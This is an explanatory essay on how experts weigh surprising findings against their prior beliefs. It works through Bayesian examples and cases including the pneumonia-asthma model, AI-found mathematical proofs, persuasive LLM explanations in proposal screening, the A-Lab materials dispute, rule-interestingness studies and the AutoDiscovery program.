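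Those forecasters could see the original evidence, so their success doesn't show how well plausibility alone predicts replication. Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers came closer to testing this in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020). They gave 233 people without training in psychology plain descriptions of 27 findings. Those who saw only the descriptions predicted 59% of the outcomes correctly, while those who also learned how strong the original evidence was got 67% right. Judging by plausibility therefore helped laypeople, but they did only somewhat better than a coin toss. Specialists may do better in their own fields.

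All of these findings came from human researchers. A machine that searches millions of combinations may produce surprising claims that are true more or less often than the ones psychologists publish, and we can't tell which from these projects.

### Asthma and pneumonia

A surprising finding can also describe the data accurately and still give the wrong answer to the question being asked. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana and colleagues (2015) trained a model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The model predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors found this absurd, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

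Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have taken that care away from the patients who needed it most.

The records were excellent evidence for the true claim that patients with asthma had died less often under the care they received, but not for the false claim that they could safely do without that care. The same records would have appeared whether or not asthma protects people, because intensive care explains them. For the claim about treatment, the likelihood ratio was therefore close to 1, and more records of the same kind would not have raised it, so the doctors' prior belief was the best information anyone had.

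They could use it only because they could see what the model had learned. In an earlier project on the same problem in the 1990s, a program that wrote readable rules had found the asthma pattern. The researchers then decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see. The case is famous because someone caught the problem, so we can't use it to estimate how often surprising patterns are artefacts of this sort.

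### When the expert's prior is wrong

An expert who correctly uses Bayes' rule to combine her prior with the evidence can still go wrong if her prior is bad. Suppose she gives claims of a certain kind a 2% chance of being true, when 30% of them are. After seeing evidence for one of these claims with a likelihood ratio of 8, she will put its probability at 14%, when it should be 77%. She will reject most of the true claims, even though every step of her reasoning will look correct.

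Enough evidence makes even a bad prior harmless, provided the prior isn't zero. Mathematics has the clearest cases. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials. It said that if such a map never squashes space flat at any point (its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant), then another polynomial map can undo it. In particular, no two points could land in the same place. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample found with Anthropic's AI model Fable, and several mathematicians have since verified it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. It sends each point (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

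- (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy)
- y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0). Even a mathematician who was certain the conjecture was true would change her mind after ten minutes of checking the arithmetic.

### The 3SUM and shortest-paths hypotheses

Most proofs are much harder to check than that. In October 2026 an AI-produced proof overturned two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² steps for 3SUM and n³ for APSP. The two assumptions, called the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, were that no method could lower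 those exponents.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP. For 3SUM on a list of a billion numbers, the lower exponent alone would save less than 2% of the work, and the method's overheads are so large that it is probably useless in practice. The result still contradicts the hypotheses, which ruled out any reduction in these exponents.

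Claude, Anthropic's AI model, discovered the central algorithm. Computer scientists already knew that both problems could be converted into multiplying two long, thin tables of numbers when only some entries of the answer are needed. The usual fast methods compute every entry. Claude's algorithm builds on Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which splits the multiplication into smaller and smaller pieces, but it skips the pieces that contribute only to unwanted entries.

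Specialists had reasons to believe the hypotheses. Decades of work on both problems had produced only slight speed-ups. Researchers had also shown that dozens of other problems were equivalent to one or the other, so a breakthrough on any of them would have been a breakthrough on the whole group. Nobody had found such a breakthrough. Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that many people came to see a closely related problem as one of the most reliably hard in the field.

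Repeated failure to find a faster method is stronger evidence that none exists when the attempts differed from one another. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a faster method exists, and that any one attempt would have a 10% chance of finding it if it did. After 30 independent failures, the probability that it exists falls to about 4%. But if all 30 attempts used the same idea, they count as one, and the probability is still about 47%.

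Alman and Vassilevska Williams had themselves tried approaches like Claude's, replacing the algebraic identity in Coppersmith's method with others, without success. Vassilevska Williams and a doctoral student, Shyan Akmal, had left notes on one such attempt untouched since 2023. After seeing Claude's proof, Vassilevska Williams gave those notes and Coppersmith's paper to two publicly available Claude models, and each worked out the key step in under an hour and a half. When she asked whether this refuted the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, both concluded that it did but expressed doubt because the result seemed too extraordinary. Without the notes, each model failed at an earlier step in all three tries.

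There had also been a warning in 2014, when the blog post *The 3SUM Assumption Is Wrong* discussed a proof that 3SUM needs only about n^1.5 comparisons between numbers, far fewer than n². The proof didn't give a faster algorithm, because it ignored the time needed to work out which comparisons to make. But it removed one possible reason for thinking 3SUM hard, and later work reduced the number of comparisons much further. Someone who revised their view as such results appeared would have been less surprised in 2026.

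### How specialists checked the proof

An Anthropic employee had asked Claude to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that relied on the hardness of a related problem. Claude found the algorithm instead, in a session with no human input. In September 2026, Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams under a confidentiality agreement and offered to pay them. They simplified and strengthened it, and used it to refute further conjectures.

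After the paper was written, an Anthropic model translated its main results into Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed logical rules. The Lean version covers the new running times for 3SUM and APSP and every earlier result they depend on. A reader who trusts Lean needs to check only that the final theorem states the intended result. Suppose a machine produces a proof that passes the checker 10% of the time when a claim is true and one time in a million when it is false. A passing proof would then be 100,000 times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false, which would raise a specialist's confidence in the refutation from 1% to 99.9%.

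Other specialists accepted the result quickly. In *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz* and earlier blog posts, Aaronson (2026) describes hearing the news during a podcast recording. He was impressed, but said he was already overfull from a run of AI results in mathematics. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), who run a blog on computational complexity, opened a November post about the result by saying they would assume the recent AI proofs were correct. By then, *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) had reworked the argument. The result contradicted the field's standard assumptions, but nobody recorded how likely these specialists had thought it was beforehand, so there is no measure of how surprised they were.

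Experts can also accept a result well before they understand it. The day after the 3SUM paper appeared, OpenAI released several hundred AI-written results, including a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson reports that his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, found the write-up almost unreadable and spent weeks reconstructing its argument with colleagues. She had always believed the conjecture and many of her colleagues had doubted it, but the Lean proof gave them all the same reason to accept it.

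The refutation of the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses was also evidence about other assumptions that rest on decades of failed attempts to disprove them. One was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-part clauses can be true. Three weeks after the 3SUM paper, OpenAI announced a refutation of the hypothesis, and a day later Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another, also checked in Lean. These results also refuted a stronger version of the hypothesis, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had listed among those their method did not refute.

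## The view that accepting plausible errors is the larger problem

Experts could be right to doubt surprising findings and still accept far too many unsurprising ones. The expert in the invented example rejected 35 correct surprising findings and accepted 100 plausible wrong ones. People who think accepting plausible errors is the larger problem expect AI to make it worse. AI systems write fluently and argue well, and people tend to believe claims presented that way even when they are false. If people keep only the output they approve of, the remaining errors will be ones they can't detect.

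### Agreement with written reasons

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 members of the public to guess whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. All of them saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time on these tasks. A quarter saw only the prediction, while the rest also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations made people follow the model more often, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make them more accurate.

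The explanations made participants more willing to accept the model's answers, but no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. An exploratory analysis suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have made them worse at this. The effect on how often people followed the model was small, though, and the participants weren't experts.

*The Narrative AI Advantage*, by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, reports a field experiment that did include experts. It took place at MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social enterprises. The researchers drew 48 proposals at random from the 531 entries in a 2024 competition on fair access to health care, and had 228 people decide which should go on to outside judges. They counted as experts the 72 screeners who were staff, reviewers or other affiliates of MIT Solve. The other 156 were students and recent graduates.

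GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, had checked each proposal against five criteria and recommended passing 20 of the 48. Three criteria were factual, such as whether a prototype existed, and two were subjective, such as whether the proposal was good enough to deserve a reviewer's time. Each screener worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with GPT-4's recommendations alone, or with its recommendations and written reasons. Screeners had two and a half minutes per proposal.

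| GPT-4's recommendation | Pass rate without AI | With advice alone | With advice and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Reject on a matter of fact | 41% | about 20% | about 20% |
| Reject on a matter of opinion | 76% | 56% | 45% |

GPT-4's reasons made a clear difference only when it recommended rejecting a proposal on a matter of opinion, and they influenced experts and students about equally. Without AI, only 24% of screeners rejected those proposals, so the advice contradicted what most screeners would have decided alone. This counts against the belief-fit view, because the reasons had the most effect where people were least inclined to agree.

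The extra agreement didn't lead to better choices. In this early version of the study, screeners who saw recommendations without reasons chose proposals that outside judges rated higher than those chosen by either of the other groups. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), covers 3,002 decisions and reports that screeners chose better with either kind of advice than without AI, but that adding reasons didn't improve quality. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the newest version, in which reasons made screeners less likely to overrule GPT-4 when it was wrong, so they rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

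So reasons increased agreement with bad advice as well as good, at least when the advice was to reject. A screener who accepted one of GPT-4's mistaken rejections also turned down a promising human idea, making both kinds of error in one decision. But the panel's opinion is only a proxy for the truth, since nobody knows which proposals would have worked.

Reasons may do less harm when people can check them. When GPT-4 recommended rejecting a proposal on factual grounds and gave its reasons, the more screeners clicked through the proposal, the more likely they were to overrule it. But the team didn't control how much people clicked, and screeners who already disagreed may have clicked more to find support for their view.

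### Selection for approval

People can also accept errors without anyone trying to persuade them. If they discard whatever they find fault with and ask for another version, the false findings they end up accepting are those whose faults they can't see. Developers train language models partly on human ratings, which may reward convincing errors in the same way.

Suppose a machine produces 1,000 findings, of which 200 are true, and reviewers accept 80% of true findings and 10% of false ones. If they see each finding once, they accept 160 true findings and 80 false ones, so 67% of what they accept is true. Now suppose the machine can rework each rejected finding and submit it again, for up to five attempts in all, and that reviewers judge every version independently. The probability that they accept a finding at some point in n attempts is

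1 − 0.2^n if the finding is true

1 − 0.9^n if it is false

| Attempts allowed | True findings accepted (of 200) | False findings accepted (of 800) | Accepted findings that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 2 | 192 | 152 | 56% |
| 3 | 198 | 217 | 48% |
| 5 | 200 | 328 | 38% |
| 10 | 200 | 521 | 28% |

By the third attempt, reviewers have accepted nearly all of the 40 true findings they rejected the first time, but almost everything resubmitted after that is false. Of the roughly 53 findings they accept on the fifth attempt, on average fewer than one is true.

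Acceptance on the first attempt has a likelihood ratio of 8, but acceptance within five attempts has a ratio of only 2.4. Anyone who knows that reviewers approved a finding, but not how many attempts it took, will probably trust it too much.

These figures assume that each judgement is independent of earlier ones. If reviewers instead gave a finding the same verdict every time, resubmission would change nothing, and 67% of accepted findings would still be true. Real reviews fall in between, because some errors are easier to spot than others. Suppose reviewers always reject four-fifths of the false findings and have a 50% chance of accepting each of the others on each attempt. They would still accept 10% of false findings on the first attempt, but after five attempts they would have accepted 155 instead of 328, and 56% of all accepted findings would be true.

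Revising a finding can make the problem even worse if the revision hides the fault that the last reviewer noticed. If the acceptance rate for false findings rises by five percentage points with each attempt, from 10% on the first to 30% on the fifth, only 27% of accepted findings will be true. But a revision may also correct the fault and make a false finding true.

Evidence from journals suggests that reviewers often judge the same paper differently. Mahoney's referees barely agreed, and about four in five of the rejected manuscripts that Siler, Lee and Bero followed were later published elsewhere. These findings don't show how many of the papers were wrong, but they do show that authors get several chances with different judges.

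Independent reviewers help if more than one has to approve a finding. If two must approve, they accept 64% of the true findings and 1% of the false ones in each round. After five rounds, 84% of accepted findings are true, and the reviewers have missed only about one true finding in 200. MIT Solve normally has two people screen each proposal separately, although they confer when they disagree. A second reviewer adds little if both overlook the same faults.

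### The A-Lab

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature* in November 2023, described the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Software chose recipes for compounds that chemists' databases predicted to be stable, robots mixed and heated the powders, and more software examined the products to identify them. The team reported making 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted in 17 days (Chemistry World, 2024).

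According to the corrected paper, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the A-Lab kept trying to make each compound until its software's analysis indicated that the target made up most of the sample or until it ran out of recipes. It tried 353 recipes, about six per target, and 30% of them produced their target. Each attempt was a new experiment, so a late success could be real, but the same software analyzed every attempt and could make the same mistake each time.

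The software identified compounds by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and chemists identify the crystal by fitting a proposed structure's predicted pattern to the measured one. A good fit doesn't prove that the structure is right, because different structures can produce nearly the same pattern.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-analysed the 41 products and two more that the team had made with human help, and concluded that none was new. They objected mainly that the A-Lab had ignored disorder. A crystal of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, for example, is ordered if each metal has its own positions and disordered if the two metals share positions at random. The Materials Project, the database that supplied the targets, contains only ordered structures because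 disorder is hard to compute. Chemists had already made disordered versions of many of the targets.

The A-Lab's software checked its samples' diffraction patterns against patterns simulated from the same database used for the predictions, so the check could miss the same errors. If the metals in one product, Mg₃NiO₄, were ordered, its pattern should have shown extra peaks, including one near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern lacked them. Five other products were probably known compounds related to the pigment Naples yellow.

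The A-Lab team had classed 36 of the 43 products as full successes. Among those 36, Leeman and colleagues found no evidence of the predicted order in 24 and very poor fits in 18, and some samples had both problems. They accepted that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, or 5% of its 58 targets, but other chemists had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023. Leeman and colleagues worked from digitised copies of the published graphs and did not claim that their own fits were definitive.

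Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the results. He agreed that a person could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later explained that they had meant the materials were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They also re-analysed the patterns by hand, and outside reviewers checked that work. The team confirmed 36 of 40 successes, called the other four inconclusive, and removed one other compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The new title omits "novel", although a summary line on PubMed Central's copy still credits the A-Lab with 41 novel compounds.

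The A-Lab's success rate is now 63% by its own team's count and 5% by its critics'. Part of the gap comes from what each side counts as success. In the corrected paper, the team counts either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target, while Leeman and colleagues object that the two can have very different properties. The two sides also disagree about what some of the patterns show. The critics were largely right about novelty, though, and *Nature*'s referees had accepted a claim that the team no longer makes.

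We don't know how surprising the referees found that claim. Each compound agreed with a database prediction, so each probably looked plausible on its own, but 41 discoveries in 17 days should have seemed surprising. The A-Lab case also shows that numbers from an automated analysis can make an error convincing even without persuasive prose.

A second case involves MatterGen, a Microsoft model that proposes new materials. It suggested a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen, and its developers reported making a disordered version. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that this version matches a compound first reported in 1971 and included in MatterGen's training data. The two published structures look different until the older one is rotated by 90 degrees. No one had previously reported the developers' exact mixture of metals, but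 Juelsholt's analysis of their X-ray data suggests that their sample was closer to the old compound than they thought.

### Errors that nobody looks for

Leeman and colleagues checked the products that the A-Lab had claimed, but not the 15 targets that it had recorded as failures. The correction also covers only the claimed successes. Neither count would include a compound that the robots had made but the software had missed. As in the invented laboratory, which tested only what its expert accepted, the number of known errors can't show that false acceptance is more common than false rejection.

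Experts also ignore machine advice that is correct. The screeners in Lane's study overruled about 40% of GPT-4's recommendations to reject when they saw no reasons, and 35% when they did. Some of those decisions were good judgement, but advice without reasons improved the screeners' choices overall, so at least some of the advice they overruled was probably correct.

Some groups, such as national security officials judging uncertain claims, tend to accept false claims more often than they reject true ones. But doctors sometimes accept a machine's wrong advice (automation bias) and sometimes override its correct advice.

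Testing will usually correct the mistake of accepting a false claim, but if nobody tests the claim, other people and machines may build on it. Juelsholt found that the Materials Project, a database that supplied part of MatterGen's training data, lists one tantalum–chromium oxide as experimentally verified in a crystal structure it doesn't have. Nobody knows how many other entries are wrong in this way, and new models continue to learn from them.

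## Which machine-found rules experts call interesting or are willing to use

Experts began judging machine-made findings in bulk in the 1990s, when researchers wrote programs that searched databases for if-then rules. These programs found far more rules than anyone could read, so researchers had to work out which ones an expert would want to see. A few checked by asking experts. Their studies are some of the earliest evidence on how experts treat machine findings that contradict their beliefs.

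### Support, confidence and lift

Take the rule "IF a patient does not know today's date, THEN the patient has early dementia". Suppose a clinic has records on 100 patients. Twenty don't know the date, 25 have early dementia, and 15 belong to both groups. If A stands for the IF part and C for the THEN part, the usual measures are:

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Support: how often the whole rule applies | P(A and C) | 15/100 = 15% |
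| Confidence: how often the rule is right when A holds | P(C given A) | 15/20 = 75% |
| Lift: how much more common C is when A holds | P(C given A) / P(C) | 75% / 25% = 3 |

A rule can score well on all of these measures and still be worthless to an expert. *Evaluating the Correlation Between Objective Rule Interestingness Measures and Real Human Interest* (Carvalho, Freitas and Ebecken, 2005) gives the classic example, "if a patient is pregnant, the patient is female." This rule has a confidence of 100% and, if half the patients are women, a lift of 2.

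*Are We Really Discovering "Interesting" Knowledge From Data?* (Freitas, 2006) collects real examples of machine-found rules. One program searched census records and found that five-year-olds don't work and that men don't give birth. Another found 29,050 rules, of which the user considered only 220 interesting or unexpected. In a third project, senior doctors learned something new from rules with a confidence of only 40 to 60%.

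The user who passed over 28,830 rules may have made no mistakes. Many of those rules may have been true but obvious, and an expert who calls such a rule uninteresting isn't denying that it is true. Counts like this one therefore don't measure how often experts reject true surprises.

### Scoring a rule against a belief

Silberschatz and Tuzhilin (1995), in *On Subjective Measures of Interestingness in Knowledge Discovery*, called measures like lift objective because they depend only on the rule and the data. They proposed subjective measures that also depend on the reader. In their view, a pattern interests someone because it is unexpected or because it is actionable, meaning the person can do something useful about it.

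They illustrated the difference with a department chair reading student evaluations. If only 8% of a class responds, when 60 to 90% is normal, the chair is surprised but can't do much about it. If a professor the chair wants to nominate for a teaching award gets good ratings again, the chair isn't surprised but can go ahead with the nomination.

To measure unexpectedness, they asked how far a pattern would move the reader's beliefs. For a single belief, the score is

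|P(belief after seeing the pattern) − P(belief before)| / P(belief before)

and a reader with several relevant beliefs adds up the scores. Suppose the chair is 85% sure that students generally rate instructors above courses, and then sees a report in which the course did better. If such a report has a 42% chance of appearing when the belief is true and a 62% chance when it is false, Bayes' rule lowers the chair's confidence to 79%, and the score is 0.067. A report that agrees with the belief, with the two chances swapped, raises the confidence to 89% and scores 0.051. (The paper gives 0.076 and 0.047, apparently because of rounding and a slip in one division.) Silberschatz and Tuzhilin proved that when the chances mirror each other in this way, and the reader thought the belief more likely true than false, a contradicting pattern never scores lower than a confirming one.

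A simpler method compares the wording of rules. Freitas describes systems in which a user writes down a general impression, such as "IF salary is high AND education is high, THEN credit is good". The program then looks for rules with a similar IF part and a different THEN part. It would flag "IF salary is above £50,000 AND the person has a degree AND a mortgage, THEN credit is bad" as surprising. But this rule covers only people with mortgages, so it and the user's general impression could both be right.

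Silberschatz and Tuzhilin also advised readers to consider checking the data when a pattern contradicts a belief they are willing to revise. For example, a record of a car covering 250 miles in two hours on an American freeway may contain a typing error. If the pattern agrees with their beliefs, they can accept the data as they stand. Checking the data after a contradiction is sensible, but a reader who checks only then will miss any recording error that produces an expected pattern. Mahoney's referees similarly overlooked a slip in a paper whose results they liked.

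Silberschatz and Tuzhilin called a belief hard if no evidence can change it. For example, a class can't return more evaluation forms than it has students, so a pattern that implies otherwise shows that the data are wrong. Treating a belief as hard makes sense for arithmetic, but an expert who did the same with an ordinary scientific belief would in effect give every contrary finding a prior probability of zero, and no amount of evidence could persuade her.

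### Measures compared with experts' ratings

Few users want to write down everything they believe before looking at their data, so most researchers relied on objective measures. By 2006 they had proposed more than 50 such measures, and they rarely showed users the resulting rules.

Ohsaki, Kitaguchi and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluation of Rule Interestingness Measures with a Clinical Dataset on Hepatitis*, compared 39 objective measures of interestingness with the opinions of one medical expert. The expert labelled two rounds of rules from a hepatitis data set as especially interesting, interesting, not understandable or not interesting, and found 12 interesting in the first round and 8 in the second.

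Freitas reports that the best correlation between any measure and the expert's labels was 0.48 in both rounds. Only one of the 39 measures reached 0.4 in the first round, and four did in the second. The rankings changed a good deal between rounds, with credibility rising from 34th to first and confidence falling from 19th to 37th. Ohsaki and colleagues were more encouraged, because six measures did fairly well in both rounds on a combined score that gave most weight to kinds of agreement other than correlation. But with 39 measures and so few interesting rules, some measures were likely to look good by luck.

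A few rules in the first round suggested that GPT, a liver enzyme doctors use to follow hepatitis, may rise and fall in a three-year cycle. This contradicted medical common sense, but the expert adopted it as a hypothesis, and rules from the second round made him more confident in it. His reaction is more informative than the correlations because an expert who simply preferred familiar findings would have rejected these rules. But both rounds used the same clinical data, so they couldn't show whether the cycle occurs in other patients.

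Carvalho and colleagues tested 11 measures for ranking rules on eight data sets, including hospital, census and university records, with one expert for each data set. Their programs found between 232 and 20,253 rules per data set. Each expert saw nine rules: the three with the highest average ranking across the measures, three from the middle and three from the bottom. The experts scored a rule 1 if they already knew the relationship, 2 if it added a little to their knowledge and 3 if it was new to them.

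One of the measures, Attribute Surprisingness, was meant to capture surprise. It is high when the variables in a rule have low information gain, meaning that each variable alone is a weak predictor of the outcome. The reasoning was that experts already know the most important variables, so a rule built from apparently unimportant ones should surprise them. This measure came last, with an average rank of 9.38 out of 11. In three of the eight data sets, the experts clearly preferred the rules it ranked lower.

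The top score on the experts' scale was for rules from which they learned something new, so this result doesn't show that they dislike surprises. It shows that the measure failed to predict what they would find new. An apparently unimportant variable may get into a rule by chance, and an expert may already know that it doesn't matter.

The results for the other measures are noisy too. Carvalho and colleagues called a correlation strong if it reached 0.6, and 31 of their 88 correlations did. But with nine rules, a single correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Freitas reports that a later test by Carvalho with 45 users found considerably weaker correlations overall.

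### Two neurologists and 32 sets of dementia rules

*Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 1997) is the most useful of these studies on false rejection because it asked experts whether they would act on the rules. It used records from an Alzheimer's disease registry, which listed each patient's age, sex, education and answers on two short memory and thinking tests. A program called FOCL learned to separate mildly impaired patients from normal ones and produced decision lists, which are short series of if-then rules that a doctor applies in order until one fits.

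Some of the rules looked absurd. One classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of schooling and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. Another in the same list treated an age over 86 as a sign of health.

The team then made a second version of FOCL with monotonicity constraints, which kept its rules consistent with what doctors expect. This version could use a wrong answer or old age only as a sign of impairment, and more schooling only as a sign of health. To compare the two versions, the team split the records at random 50 times, each time training on 210 patients and testing on the other 105.

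They also had each version produce 16 decision lists. Two neurologists saw all 32 in random order, each printed on a separate sheet, and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on patients left out of training | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Average number of conditions in a list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
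| Conditions that contradict expectations | 2.13 | 0 |
| First neurologist's average willingness | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Second neurologist's average willingness | 0.25 | 2.38 |

Both neurologists preferred the lists that fitted their expectations, and both preferences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Their ratings also correlated more strongly with the number of contradictions in a list than with its length. The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to make rules comprehensible, but the second had no connection with it and didn't know its purpose.

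This is good evidence for the belief-fit view, because the experts were much less willing to use the version of the program that contradicted them, even though both versions were equally accurate.

However, Pazzani and colleagues report in a footnote that they also ran the program with every expectation reversed, so that it could treat old age, for instance, only as a sign of health. Accuracy fell to 88.1%, with about a quarter more mistakes, so the doctors' expectations contained information about who was impaired. The paper doesn't mention any accuracy figures on the sheets, and a neurologist without them had good reason to treat a rule's fit with expectations as a clue to its accuracy.

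A list that classifies as many patients correctly as any other can still contain a claim about dementia that is almost certainly false, such as "not knowing the date is a sign of health." Pazzani and colleagues explain how such conditions get into the lists. The program chooses the later conditions in a rule using only the few patients who meet the earlier ones, and chance patterns are common in small groups. Several conditions may also separate the patients about equally well, and the program may then pick a strange one over a sensible one. The neurologists could therefore have been right to disbelieve the odd conditions, even if they were wrong to think that the lists would work badly.

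The accuracy figures are averages over the 50 random splits, not scores for the 32 lists the experts saw, so we can't tell how often the experts were wrong about particular lists. The lists with the most contradictions may have been somewhat less accurate than the rest.

Fit with expectations doesn't fully explain their answers, either. The second neurologist gave even the lists that matched expectations only 2.38 out of 10. In the team's earlier work, several kinds of learning program had screened patients more accurately than the fixed cut-off on total test score that doctors normally used. If these lists were also more accurate than the cut-off, the second neurologist was turning down an improvement whether or not it matched expectations.

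A follow-up, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), repeated the comparison on dementia screening and extended it to assessing the risk of intellectual disability. Experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules, which were at least as accurate as the unconstrained ones.

### Finding a rule interesting without acting on it

The hepatitis expert welcomed rules that contradicted medical common sense, while the neurologists didn't want to use rules that contradicted their expectations. These reactions are compatible because the researchers asked them different questions. The hepatitis expert judged whether a rule was interesting, and a wrong yes would only waste some time on a bad hypothesis. The neurologists had to imagine screening patients with the rules, where a bad rule could leave someone with dementia undiagnosed. Accepting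 a false rule does more harm in screening, so an expert should demand stronger evidence there.

An expert can therefore call a surprising rule interesting and still refuse to act on it. Pazzani and colleagues wrote that doctors could have tolerated violations of their expectations if accuracy had required them, and that trying to explain such violations might lead to new insights. But they didn't ask the neurologists whether any of the odd rules deserved further study, and Ohsaki's team didn't report whether the hepatitis expert would have treated anyone differently because of the three-year cycle. No expert in these studies rated the same rules for both interest and willingness to use them, so we don't know how often the two judgements differ.

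A scientist who won't change a treatment based on a surprising AI finding, but makes it the next thing to test, has not rejected the finding. The asthma rule in the pneumonia data deserved that response, because it was well worth investigating but dangerous to follow.

### AutoDiscovery

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses surprise to decide what to investigate. The program starts with a data set and no research question. A language model proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it on the data, and interprets the result. The program then concentrates on lines of inquiry whose results have changed the model's answers.

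It measures this change as Bayesian surprise. In the main experiments, the program asked the model 30 times whether a hypothesis was true, then showed it the test results and asked 30 more times. If the model answers "true" k times out of n before the results and m times out of n after them, the program represents its belief as

before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

after: Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + 2n − k − m)

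A Beta distribution is a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1, and its mean is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one curve lies from another:

surprise = ∫ after(θ) × ln[after(θ) / before(θ)] dθ

The original version counted a hypothesis as surprising only if the mean also crossed 0.5. For example, if the model answered "true" 6 times out of 30 before seeing the results and 27 times out of 30 after, the mean would rise from 0.22 to 0.55, and the surprise, measured as a divergence, would be about 7.6. In February 2026 the team replaced the divergence with the change in the mean, which is easier to interpret and is 0.33 in this example.

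The program pools the answers from before and after the test, which isn't quite the Bayes' rule an ideal judge would apply. To show why they wanted an explicit way to keep the prior, the team took a claim that the model considered 96% likely, that health is a strong predictor of lifespan, and showed the model 25 facts for it and 25 against. The model's own estimate dropped to 51%, while the pooled estimate was 74%. If the facts on the two sides were equally strong, the right answer was still 96%. The model's estimate of a well-founded claim fell far too easily, which is the opposite of what the belief-fit view says about experts.

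To test whether the program's surprising hypotheses also surprised people, the team used Prolific, an online research panel, to recruit raters with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject. Three raters judged each of 1,620 hypotheses from four data sets, using a slider to rate how likely it was to be true. The raters were surprised by 67% of the hypotheses found by searching for Bayesian surprise, but by only 11% of those found by searching for hypotheses that the model labeled surprising when prompted directly.

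The paper calls the raters domain experts, but the team selected them by degree rather than by field, and they typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Among raters who said they knew the subject well, the figure was 62%.

The same study found almost no link between surprise and interest. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters' average interest score was 0.73 for hypotheses found through Bayesian surprise and 0.73 to 0.76 for those found with the other three search targets. Usefulness ratings were also nearly identical. Surprise seems neither to have attracted these raters nor to have put them off, but they had nothing at stake and were not asked to choose which hypotheses to pursue.

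Some of the program's surprises are less impressive than they sound. *StatefulDiscovery* (2026) points out that the model's belief in a hypothesis usually falls after the test, so many top-ranked surprises are cases where the model's own guess was wrong. The original program also did not take its earlier findings into account. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) showed specialists some of its surprising hypotheses together with similar earlier results. The specialists thought the earlier results were relevant to 13 of 44 hypotheses in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science. When the team gave the model up to 25 related earlier findings before asking for its belief, the number of surprises fell by 37%.

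### A surprising result about breast cancer

In August 2026 a team of oncologists and AutoDiscovery's developers reported a result that they had followed up in the laboratory (Majumder, Linak and colleagues, *Surprisal-based large language models reveal immunologic insights in lobular breast cancer*). They first ran the program on a heavily studied public data set of about 1,100 breast cancers. It tested 100 hypotheses, and 27 of them looked more likely after testing, but the team judged none of the 27 clinically useful. An oncologist then spent about four hours writing short comments on them, which the team fed into a second run of 500 hypotheses.

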